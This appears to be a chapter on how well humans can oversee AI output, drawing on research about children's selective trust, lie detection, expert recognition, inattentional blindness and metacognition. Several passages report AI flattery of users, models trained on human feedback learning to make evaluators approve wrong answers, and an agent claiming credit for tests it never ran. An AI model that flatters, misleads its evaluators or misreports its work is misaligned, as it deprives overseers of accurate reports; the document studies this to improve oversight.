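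Even older children can remember what an unreliable speaker tells them. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026), in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, found that 24 children aged four to seven remembered new names for new objects whether or not the speaker had been accurate. They also describe an experiment by Sabbagh and Shafman that separates memory from belief. Children could recall which object an ignorant speaker had called a "modi", but when asked which object really is a modi, they tended to rely on a knowledgeable speaker. An overseer may likewise remember a claim they rejected, and could then forget that it came from a bad source.

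### Do infants prefer those who help?

The case for an innate honesty check would be much stronger if people could recognise good intentions in their first year. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that they could. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

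Later attempts to repeat this mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), was by ManyBabies, a collaboration of dozens of laboratories that run the same experiment. In it, 49.34% of the infants preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object with no goal of its own, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

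Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, defend the wider finding that infants prefer helpers. They used a different story, in which a puppet bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it, and they measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Woo and colleagues add that pooled estimates still favour a preference for helpers even when they include the failed replications. But their experiment was small, and looking longer at a puppet is weaker evidence of a preference than reaching for it. The original hill experiment is now weak evidence, and the broader claim is unsettled.

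Their other experiments are more relevant to AI, because they involved rabbits that behaved inconsistently. When a rabbit acted one way four times and the other way once, the infants showed no reliable preference for the more helpful rabbit and did not look significantly longer when its behaviour changed. Adults can judge inconsistent people, but Woo and colleagues note that adults give extra weight to what they learn first. An AI system that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong is also inconsistent, so an overseer who sees it do well in the first week may give too little weight to later mistakes, though none of these experiments involved AI.

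### Evolved or culturally learned

As an alternative to the evolutionary account, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that distinctively human abilities such as imitation, language and mind reading (working out what others think and want) are products of cultural rather than genetic evolution. On this view, children build these specialised abilities by using general learning mechanisms to learn from the people around them, which is how each generation passes the abilities on to the next.

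The dispute matters for vigilance because Sperber and colleagues say that spotting deception requires mind reading. The listener has to grasp that the speaker believes one thing and wants the listener to believe another. If Heyes is right that people learn mind reading from others, they must also learn a large part of vigilance that way, even if they are born with some general wariness.

Heyes has also proposed a simpler explanation of children's selective trust. An accurate speaker's words match what the child sees, so the child may pay more attention to that speaker and learn more from her without judging her at all. Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation, and the five-year-olds' eye movements did not support it. These children seemed to choose by judging that one woman was reliable and the other was not. This counts against the attention account at age five, but it does not show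 that the judgement is innate. The two-year-olds' failure would be expected whether children learn to make such judgements or the ability matures late.

Animal experiments might settle whether object permanence is innate, but they cannot do so for selective trust because no other species talks. Vervet and rhesus monkeys do stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has given several false alarms, but Sperber and colleagues think the monkeys may treat these calls as noise rather than understand and reject them. Selective trust is present by about age four, but whether it is innate or learned remains unresolved.

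A related dispute concerns cheating. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Testing the rule requires turning over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. When the rule is instead that beer drinkers must be over 18, about three quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

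Leda Cosmides and John Tooby attribute the difference to a specialised, evolved ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Familiarity with drinking laws does not fully explain it, because people also did well with rules Cosmides invented, such as one that only men with a facial tattoo may eat cassava root. When she reversed a rule so that the logically correct cards were no longer the ones that would expose a cheat, most people still chose the cards that would expose one.

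In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) reply that people choose whichever cards the wording and context make relevant. They wrote problems in which nobody could cheat but the rule-breaking case was easy to picture and worth looking for, and most people solved these too. Cosmides and Tooby's side later pointed to a man with brain damage who did much worse at finding cheats than at finding people who ignored safety precautions, although the two kinds of puzzle had the same logical form. A purely general account has trouble explaining this result, but it comes from only one patient. Sperber himself believes in evolved vigilance but thinks the selection task is poor evidence for it.

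Both accounts suggest a similar way to help an overseer. Overseers could use a checklist to check whether an agent has taken credit for a test it did not run, instead of whether its report is accurate. This wording describes a cheat and makes the important case easy to picture. No experiment has tested it on people who oversee AI.

### How well adults detect lies

Adults are poor at telling when someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from more than 24,000 people who judged whether speakers were lying, with no special equipment or outside evidence. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly labelled 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. If calling a lie a lie counts as a hit, and calling a truth a lie counts as a false alarm, then

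$$d' = z(0.47) - z(0.39) \approx 0.20, \qquad c \approx 0.18$$

This is far below even checker B's d′ of 0.84 in the earlier example. The positive criterion means people lean towards belief. Training does not make the task easy, and Sperber and colleagues point out that people struggle to detect lies even from three-year-olds.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that the lean towards belief is sensible. In truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest and do not consider deception until something prompts them to. Since most statements are honest, this usually works. If a share *h* of statements is honest, people who judge as well as those in the review will be right with probability

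$$0.61h + 0.47(1-h)$$

When nine statements in ten are honest, this comes to about 60%, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Likewise, an overseer who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will score 95% for accuracy but catch none of the model's errors.

Researchers disagree about whether people trust by default. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw each one labelled true or false. When they were distracted during the label "false", they tended to remember the statement as true, as if they had believed it before evaluating it. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such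 as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise when to be suspicious if they were not already watching for signs. They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people monitor each other's paths without thinking and become more alert when someone behaves oddly.

For someone checking AI output, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Both accept that low-level trust turns to doubt when something triggers it, so the important question is whether a faulty answer contains anything to raise doubt. Levine lists several things that can make people suspicious, but most of them are missing or uninformative when the source is a language model.

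| What makes people suspect a speaker | What a reader gets from a language model |
|---|---|
| A motive to deceive | No obvious personal stake in the answer |
| A dishonest manner | No face or nerves, and an even tone |
| A story that does not hang together | Text that usually hangs together, right or wrong |
| A conflict with known facts | The same conflict, if the reader knows the facts |
| A warning from someone else | A general notice that the system makes mistakes, which appears with right and wrong answers alike |

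### Why the usual cues mislead

Fluency, confidence, detail and references are useful cues among people because they are hard to fake. It usually takes years of study to talk fluently about pharmacology. A confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses credibility, and a detailed story gives listeners more chances to catch a lie. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because of this scrutiny.

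This scrutiny does not work the same way on a language model. A model can produce an invented reference as easily as a real one. It faces no social or professional consequences when a reader catches the error, and one bad answer among millions hardly affects its developer's reputation. The cues are therefore much less reliable signs of knowledge, but people still respond to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

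People start treating detail as a sign of knowledge early in life. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children preferred to learn from speakers who had made informative claims over speakers who had said only things that were true by definition, even though the children could not tell whether the informative claims were true. By age five, the preference appeared on every measure. It makes sense when learning from people, who seldom invent details about scientific topics, but it is a poor way to judge a model, which can add detail to any answer.

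Young children may have one advantage over adults in judging sources. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds based their trust in voice assistants and robots on past accuracy, but still trusted humans who had been wrong.

### Experiments with wrong AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers that came with them were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

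In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether 308 people followed a model's answers. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. In signal-detection terms, this looks more like a shift in the criterion than a gain in sensitivity, since people became readier to accept any answer. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as Sperber and colleagues' account of the content check would predict.

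In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that citations raised people's trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. These results probably differ because citations help readers who open them but reassure those who don't. Ding and colleagues' participants reported less trust when they had checked the citations. An organisation that wants citations to improve oversight should therefore require someone to open them and should record whether they did.

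Stated uncertainty has mixed effects too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Li and Aral highlighted parts of the answer to show how confident the system was, and this lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. A warning helps readers find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, as the reworded explanations did for Steyvers and colleagues.

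Flattery is harder to resist because an answer that agrees with the reader automatically passes the content check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly. These conflicts had no established correct answers, so the experiments do not measure how many factual errors flattery hides. They do suggest that an overseer should be careful when an AI report confirms what they already thought.

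### Training on human approval

Some of these misleading cues may come from training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which reward whatever raters approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early demonstration of this danger, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve its wrong answers, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

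In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Developers now also train models on mathematics and code with programs that check the answers, which makes a persuasive style less useful in those subjects. Programs can seldom check advice, summaries and reports in full, so a persuasive style remains more useful there. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which heavy use of AI makes people worse at overseeing it and their weaker judgements then go back into training.

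An overseer can still judge a model's competence by its record, much as the preschoolers did. The record has to be specific to the topic, because a model that summarises contracts well may be unreliable about drug doses. Someone also has to determine which past answers were wrong, and in many fields only an expert can do that.

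## Recognising errors through trained expertise

A pharmacologist may see that the dose in the painkiller report is wrong before doing any calculation. Psychologists explain such quick judgements as recognition. Over years of practice, an expert memorises many patterns from the field. When a new case resembles some of these patterns, the expert recalls them and what usually accompanies them, such as the normal dose or the likely cause. If the case mostly fits a pattern but departs from it in one respect, the expert senses that something is wrong, often before being able to say what.

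### What chess masters remember

Much of this account comes from research on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then set out the pieces from memory on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the players placed only two or three correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

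The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon argue that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but that an item can be a group of pieces the player knows as a unit, which they call a chunk. Five chunks of four or five pieces each include most of the pieces on a board. A random board has few familiar groups, so the master has to remember single pieces like anyone else. A common estimate is that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 chunks.

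The master also complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable". This reaction is close to what a checker needs, because the patterns that help an expert remember normal cases also make abnormal ones stand out.

The 1973 experiment had only three players, and later work corrected part of its result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) brought together 13 experiments that had used random boards. In all but the 1973 experiment, the strongest group of players remembered more than the weakest. The advantage was small: a difference of 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players' strength, meant about five extra pieces remembered on real positions and about one on random positions. Gobet and Simon think that someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them by chance even on a random board.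 Their computer simulations behaved the same way.

If checking AI output works similarly, experts will lose most of this advantage when a system produces work unlike anything they have seen. They may still see that the work is strange, as a master can see that a board makes no sense, but this helps much less when the task is new and a correct answer would look strange too than when sound work in the field looks familiar.

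### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Experts often have strong intuitions that turn out to be worthless. When Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he understood each one well, and he still felt this after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Gary Klein found the opposite among commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it successfully if they foresaw no problem.

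The two psychologists expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, and mostly did not. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go together with the thing the expert is judging.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with good feedback about which judgements were right.

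Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a set of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these cues to train new nurses.

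Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgement appears only under specifiable conditions. An expert's confidence is not one of these conditions, and Kahneman and Klein stress that skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel exactly alike. An organisation deciding whether to trust a checker should therefore look at what the checker has had the chance to learn.

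Radiologists see thousands of scans, and diseases change tissue in fairly regular ways. Biopsies and later scans provide feedback, but it is slow and uneven. A radiologist who raises a false alarm will often hear about it within weeks, whereas a cancer she missed may appear years later at another hospital.

Code is also very regular. Gobet and Simon note that other researchers found the same pattern with computer programs as with chess, with experts doing better than novices on meaningful material but not on scrambled material. A reviewer can run a program and see at once if it crashes, but silent defects are not revealed this way. AI models learn to write code from existing code, so their faulty programs often have a familiar layout and sensible names. A reviewer may recognise these and overlook the logic. This is a guess based on how recognition works, and the chess and programming experiments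 did not test it.

Long-range political forecasts fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for many years and found that they were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee. Tetlock's later tournaments identified people who forecast consistently better than others, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. If an AI system predicts the state of the world in 2050, an expert can check its arithmetic, its sources and its account of the present, but the expert's feeling that the prediction is wrong should count for little.

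Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A milder problem could arise if a company throws away every AI draft that its reviewer rejects. The reviewer would never learn which of those drafts were sound, and might come to trust a cue that produces mostly false alarms.

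### What radiologists see in a glimpse

Radiologists sometimes say that a scan looks wrong before they have found anything in it. In *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013), Karla Evans and her colleagues tested this on radiologists and on cytologists, who look for disease in samples of cells. The experts saw each image for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They rated how abnormal it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100 and then marked on an empty outline where they thought the abnormality was.

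Radiologists reached a sensitivity (d′) of about 1 and cytologists about 1.2. People without the training scored about 0.25 or less, which did not differ reliably from chance. The experts' marks on the outline were no better than guesses, so they had noticed that something was wrong without finding where it was. This is the clearest experimental case of people succeeding at the first of these two steps of checking while failing at the second.

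A d′ of 1 is impressive after only a glimpse, but it is too low for a diagnosis. A checker with this sensitivity and a neutral criterion flags about 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones. If 5 women in a group of 1,000 have breast cancer, the checker would flag three or four of them, along with about 308 of the 995 healthy women, so only about one alarm in 90 would be correct. Radiologists use the first impression to guide a search. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, which reviews this research, reports that they look directly at two thirds of cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram, while inexperienced colleagues have to examine most of the image.

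In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* by Evans, Haygood and colleagues, radiologists could often identify women with cancer after glimpsing a mammogram of the breast without the tumour. They were therefore not relying only on seeing the tumour. Tissue with no visible lesion must contain some sign of the disease, or of a high risk of it.

An expert's first impression might therefore add something to an AI system's reading. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, 19 breast radiologists assessed 60 cases twice, once from a half-second flash and once in the usual way. The study concluded that first impressions contain evidence of cancer that complements what people or machines get from detailed inspection. A hospital could test this cheaply by recording a radiologist's first impression before showing the AI's verdict.

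People can learn this skill, and some of it quickly. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) gave 15 people with no medical training nine practice sessions. The only feedback was each mammogram's category, not where any lesion was. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 were better at sensing abnormality in half a second, even in mammograms with no visible lesion. This is good evidence of learning because the same people took the test before and after training.

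*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result with 20 novices and microscope images of tissue. Part of their skill was related to how quickly they learned what normal tissue looks like, and the study suggests that training radiologists and pathologists directly on normal images may help them detect abnormal ones. The same might be true of other checking jobs. A reviewer who has seen only an AI system's failures would have no correct output to compare them with.

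### What radiologists miss in a search

Expertise also directs attention, which can make experts miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

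Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on another task. Later studies have found it in other medical staff. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an online survey in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees reviewed five simulated patients. The fifth patient's chest X-ray showed a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Only 34 people reported it, and experience made little difference.

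*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed something unexpected while doing another task. Experts might have more attention to spare because they find the main task easier, but the studies were small, and the result is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage for experts to a large advantage. It made no notable difference whether the unexpected thing was relevant to the experts' field, which weakens the objection that radiologists miss gorillas only because gorillas have no medical importance.

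Expertise may sometimes make the problem worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the fingerprints people were comparing, and professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as part of the analysts' skill rather than a flaw, because the analysts had learned to ignore whatever does not help to match a print.

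The same filtering is a risk when people check an AI system's work, because AI systems make some errors that a human colleague would never make. A radiologist who checks whether a program has marked the right nodules may not notice that it has attached another patient's scan. A second person who looks over the whole case with no particular target might catch such errors, though none of these gorilla studies tested this.

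### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

Experts can also miss an error that contradicts something they know well. When Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people in 1981 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. This effect, now called the Moses illusion, depends on the wrong name being similar to the right one. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible with a story about water. If the question names Richard Nixon instead, people notice the error at once.

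Errors in AI-generated text will often resemble the one in the Moses illusion. A language model tends to choose words that fit their context, so when it gets a drug or a court case wrong, it is likely to name a similar one.

Specialist knowledge helps people notice such errors, but they still miss some. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false assumptions, such as one about the state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they went to California for gold). The students knew that some questions contained errors, and they were looking for them. They missed fewer errors in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

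Repetition can also make people less likely to use what they know. Repeated statements are easier to process, and people tend to take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) reports experiments in which participants read a set of statements and later judged the truth of those statements and some new ones. Repetition raised belief in false statements, including ones that contradicted facts the participants knew, such as which ocean is the largest. Psychologists had assumed that this effect of repetition, called the illusory truth effect, applied only to claims whose truth people did not know.

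Fazio and colleagues proposed that fluency comes first and people search their memory only if a statement does not feel fluent. The alternative is that people search their memory first and use fluency only when they find nothing. Let *K* be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that the statement feels fluent enough to accept, and *G* the probability of guessing "true". The probability of calling a false statement true is then

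$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

The two accounts differ most for facts that people know well. Suppose that *K* is 0.95 and *G* is 0.5, and that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. Acceptance of the false statement then rises from about 12% to 22% if fluency comes first, but stays at about 3% if knowledge comes first.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised both models and found that seven existing datasets did not show which was better. Its new experiments favoured the knowledge-based model. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd falsehoods. Repetition affected judgements of the absurd ones least, but still affected them. In a second experiment, a helpful hint before each statement made people more accurate overall but did not reduce the effect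 of repetition. Knowledge probably protects people more than Fazio and colleagues concluded, but the protection is incomplete.

An AI-written report often makes the same claim in its summary, main text and conclusion, so a reader may find a false claim more believable by the third time. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that people resisted this effect if they had judged the claim's accuracy when they first read it. Warren's account of the study, *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (2019), advises readers to behave like fact-checkers, which requires some knowledge of the subject. An overseer with that knowledge should probably check each claim where it first appears, rather than first reading the whole report for its general sense.

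### Recognising text written by AI

People can also become experts on AI output itself. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to read short non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Each of the five experiments used 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a model had written for the same titles.

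Four of the first five readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones (a d′ of roughly 0.1). The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with a similar background. Together, the five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones (a d′ of roughly 3.3). The four infrequent users performed close to chance but were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

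Frequent users recognised words that models of the time overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although the human articles contained more grammatical errors.

The frequent users may have met Kahneman and Klein's second condition even though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. People who ask a chatbot for a draft know that it wrote the text, so ordinary use gives them thousands of correctly labelled examples. This explanation is an inference, because Russell and colleagues chose readers for their experience rather than assigning people to use a chatbot. A talent for editing could therefore account for part of the difference.

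The later experiments tested whether the skill still worked on text from a different model or after an attempt to disguise the text. The table shows the share of AI articles that the five frequent users caught.

| Source of the AI articles | Average reader | Weakest reader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
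| o1-Pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-Pro, instructed to sound human | 74% | 0% | 100% |

The panel's majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, and Pangram was the only automatic detector that came close to this accuracy. But one panel member treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and so failed to detect a model that could write informally. Another relied heavily on a mental list of overused words but had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. In the experiment with Claude, this reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-generated. Readers who used several kinds of cue coped better with the change of model.

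An employer who depends on one such reader therefore takes a considerable risk each time a new model comes out. Even o1-Pro dates from December 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. The words and habits that helped readers recognise text from 2024 models may be of little use with newer ones. The ability to learn such habits may last longer, provided that people keep using new models and paying attention to the text they produce.

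Recognising an AI system's style is also different from recognising its mistakes. An article full of telltale phrases can be accurate, and an overseer usually already knows that a machine produced the work. The study is relevant to oversight because it suggests that people can learn a model's habits just by working with it. They might learn its habitual errors in the same way, especially if they find out afterwards which answers were wrong, but Russell and colleagues did not test this.

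### How far expertise transfers

Trained recognition is narrow. Gobet and Simon review the few studies of chess players' abilities outside chess and report that the players had no advantage over other people. In one of these studies, from 1927, top masters did better than a control group on tests that used chess material but no better on other tests. The chunk theory predicts this, since knowing 50,000 arrangements of chess pieces does not help a player remember anything else.

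Professionals can be more skilled at some parts of their work than at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A job title is therefore a poor guide to which AI errors someone will catch. A hospital that wants a physician to check a program's diagnoses should ask whether that physician has often seen the condition being diagnosed and learned how the cases turned out.

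Experts sometimes know the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise anomalous cases as a mark of real expertise. This ability may be as useful to an overseer as recognising particular errors, because they can then tell when to stop relying on a quick look and call in someone else.

Although the patterns are specific to a field, people learn them with abilities that nearly everyone has. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* notes that anyone can grasp the general meaning of a scene within about a tenth of a second, and may be sure that it contains an animal without knowing which animal or where. Most people who see a mammogram this briefly recognise only that it is a mammogram. Radiologists seem to use the same fast process, but their training lets them distinguish normal tissue from abnormal at a glance.

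Infants can also pick up regularities without instruction. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds a continuous stream of made-up speech for two minutes. The infants then distinguished groups of syllables that had always occurred together from groups that had not. Nobody has shown that radiologists learn to read mammograms through the same mechanism, but Raat and colleagues' volunteers also learned from examples without being told what to look for.

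Training does not seem to remove the limits of these older abilities either. The chess master in Chase and Simon's study could hold no more items in short-term memory than the beginner could. An item might be a single pawn for the beginner and a castled king with the pawns that protect it for the master.

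## Doubt, confidence and attention while checking

Checkers who know what an error looks like can still miss one if they have stopped looking. People mostly look harder when something makes them doubt, such as a failed test or a feeling that something is wrong. Some form of that feeling seems to exist in infancy, but people also learn how to interpret it.

### The brain's response to errors

When an adult presses the wrong key in a laboratory task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, about a tenth of a second later. It appears before anyone has told the person about the mistake. One common explanation is that the brain compares the response the person made with the one they should have made. *Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments* cites studies that link the signal to slower and more accurate answers afterwards,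 but adds that researchers disagree about what the signal means.

*Infant brains detect arithmetic errors* (Berger, Tzur and Posner, 2006) looked for something similar in infants aged six to nine months. According to Live Science's *Baby Brains are Wired For Math*, the 24 infants watched a videotaped puppet show. In one scene a doll appeared, a second doll joined it behind a screen, and the infants then saw either two dolls or only one. They looked longer at the wrong result. Their brain activity was also more negative after the wrong result, and its pattern of frequencies was like that of adults who see a wrong equation.

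These infants were reacting to a wrong result that someone else showed them, not to their own mistake, and an overseer has to do the same. But this reaction depends on expecting a different result, and for most professional work people have to learn what to expect. Adults who see "4 × 7 = 26" show a different brain response within half a second, which *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* attributes to multiplication facts stored in memory. Researchers did not find this response in children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers.

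*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) tested whether infants also register their own mistakes. Fifty-five twelve-month-olds briefly saw a face on the left or right of a screen. They tended to look towards the side where it had been, and a clearly visible face later appeared there as a reward. Before the reward appeared, infants who had looked to the correct side waited longer than those who had looked to the wrong side. Their brain activity was also more negative after a wrong choice. Both differences appeared only when the first face had stayed on screen long enough for the infants to do better than chance.

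The infants' signal took about four times as long to appear as an adult's. Goupil and Kouider did not find the later positive wave that appears when adults consciously notice an error, although the infants' eye movements might have masked it. Evidence from such young children is limited. *EEG time-frequency dynamics of early cognitive control development* reports that another sign of error monitoring, a rise in certain slow brain rhythms after a child's own mistake, has not been documented before age four.

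### Toddlers who ask for help

A feeling of doubt is useful to a checker only if it changes what the checker does. *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested whether doubt changes what toddlers do, using 80 children aged 20 months. Each toddler had to remember for 3 to 12 seconds which of two boxes held a toy, then point to that box. In some trials a curtain blocked the view while the experimenter hid the toy, so the toddler could only guess. Half the toddlers had learned that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing.

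When the toddlers in this group did point, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the other group. They gave fewer wrong answers over the whole session but about as many right ones, which suggests that they asked for help mainly when they would otherwise have made a mistake. Toddlers who regularly asked for help did so more often after a longer delay, and more often still when they hadn't seen where the toy went.

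Goupil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the toddlers had simply learned to avoid the kinds of trial in which they seldom succeeded. Each toddler had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, which left little opportunity to learn this, and requests for help did not become more common as the session went on. But 14 of the 40 toddlers who could ask for help never did, and these 14 performed no better than the group that could not ask. They may have felt sure every time, or they may not have understood that they could ask.

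### Learning what doubt means

In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) accept that infants may inherit a basic ability to monitor their own thinking. They distinguish this from explicit metacognition, which is conscious and usually slow, and which people can report and reason with. Skilled typists show both kinds when they make an error: they automatically type the next key slightly late, and a separate process lets them report the error. Heyes and colleagues argue that people acquire the explicit kind mainly by learning from others.

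On this account, a child has to learn to tell doubt from other feelings such as fear, to work out what it means, and to express it so that others understand it. The best evidence concerns learning what doubt means. In experiments where true statements were hard to read and false ones were easy, people began to take ease of reading as a sign of falsehood instead of truth. Teachers sometimes give a similar lesson before difficult comprehension tests, telling children to reread any question that seems easy in case the obvious answer is a trap.

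Some of this learning carries over to other tasks. In one experiment, feedback on people's confidence in what they saw also improved the match between confidence and accuracy in a memory test. In another, researchers randomly assigned people to mindfulness meditation training or nutrition advice, and the meditators became better at telling when their memories were right.

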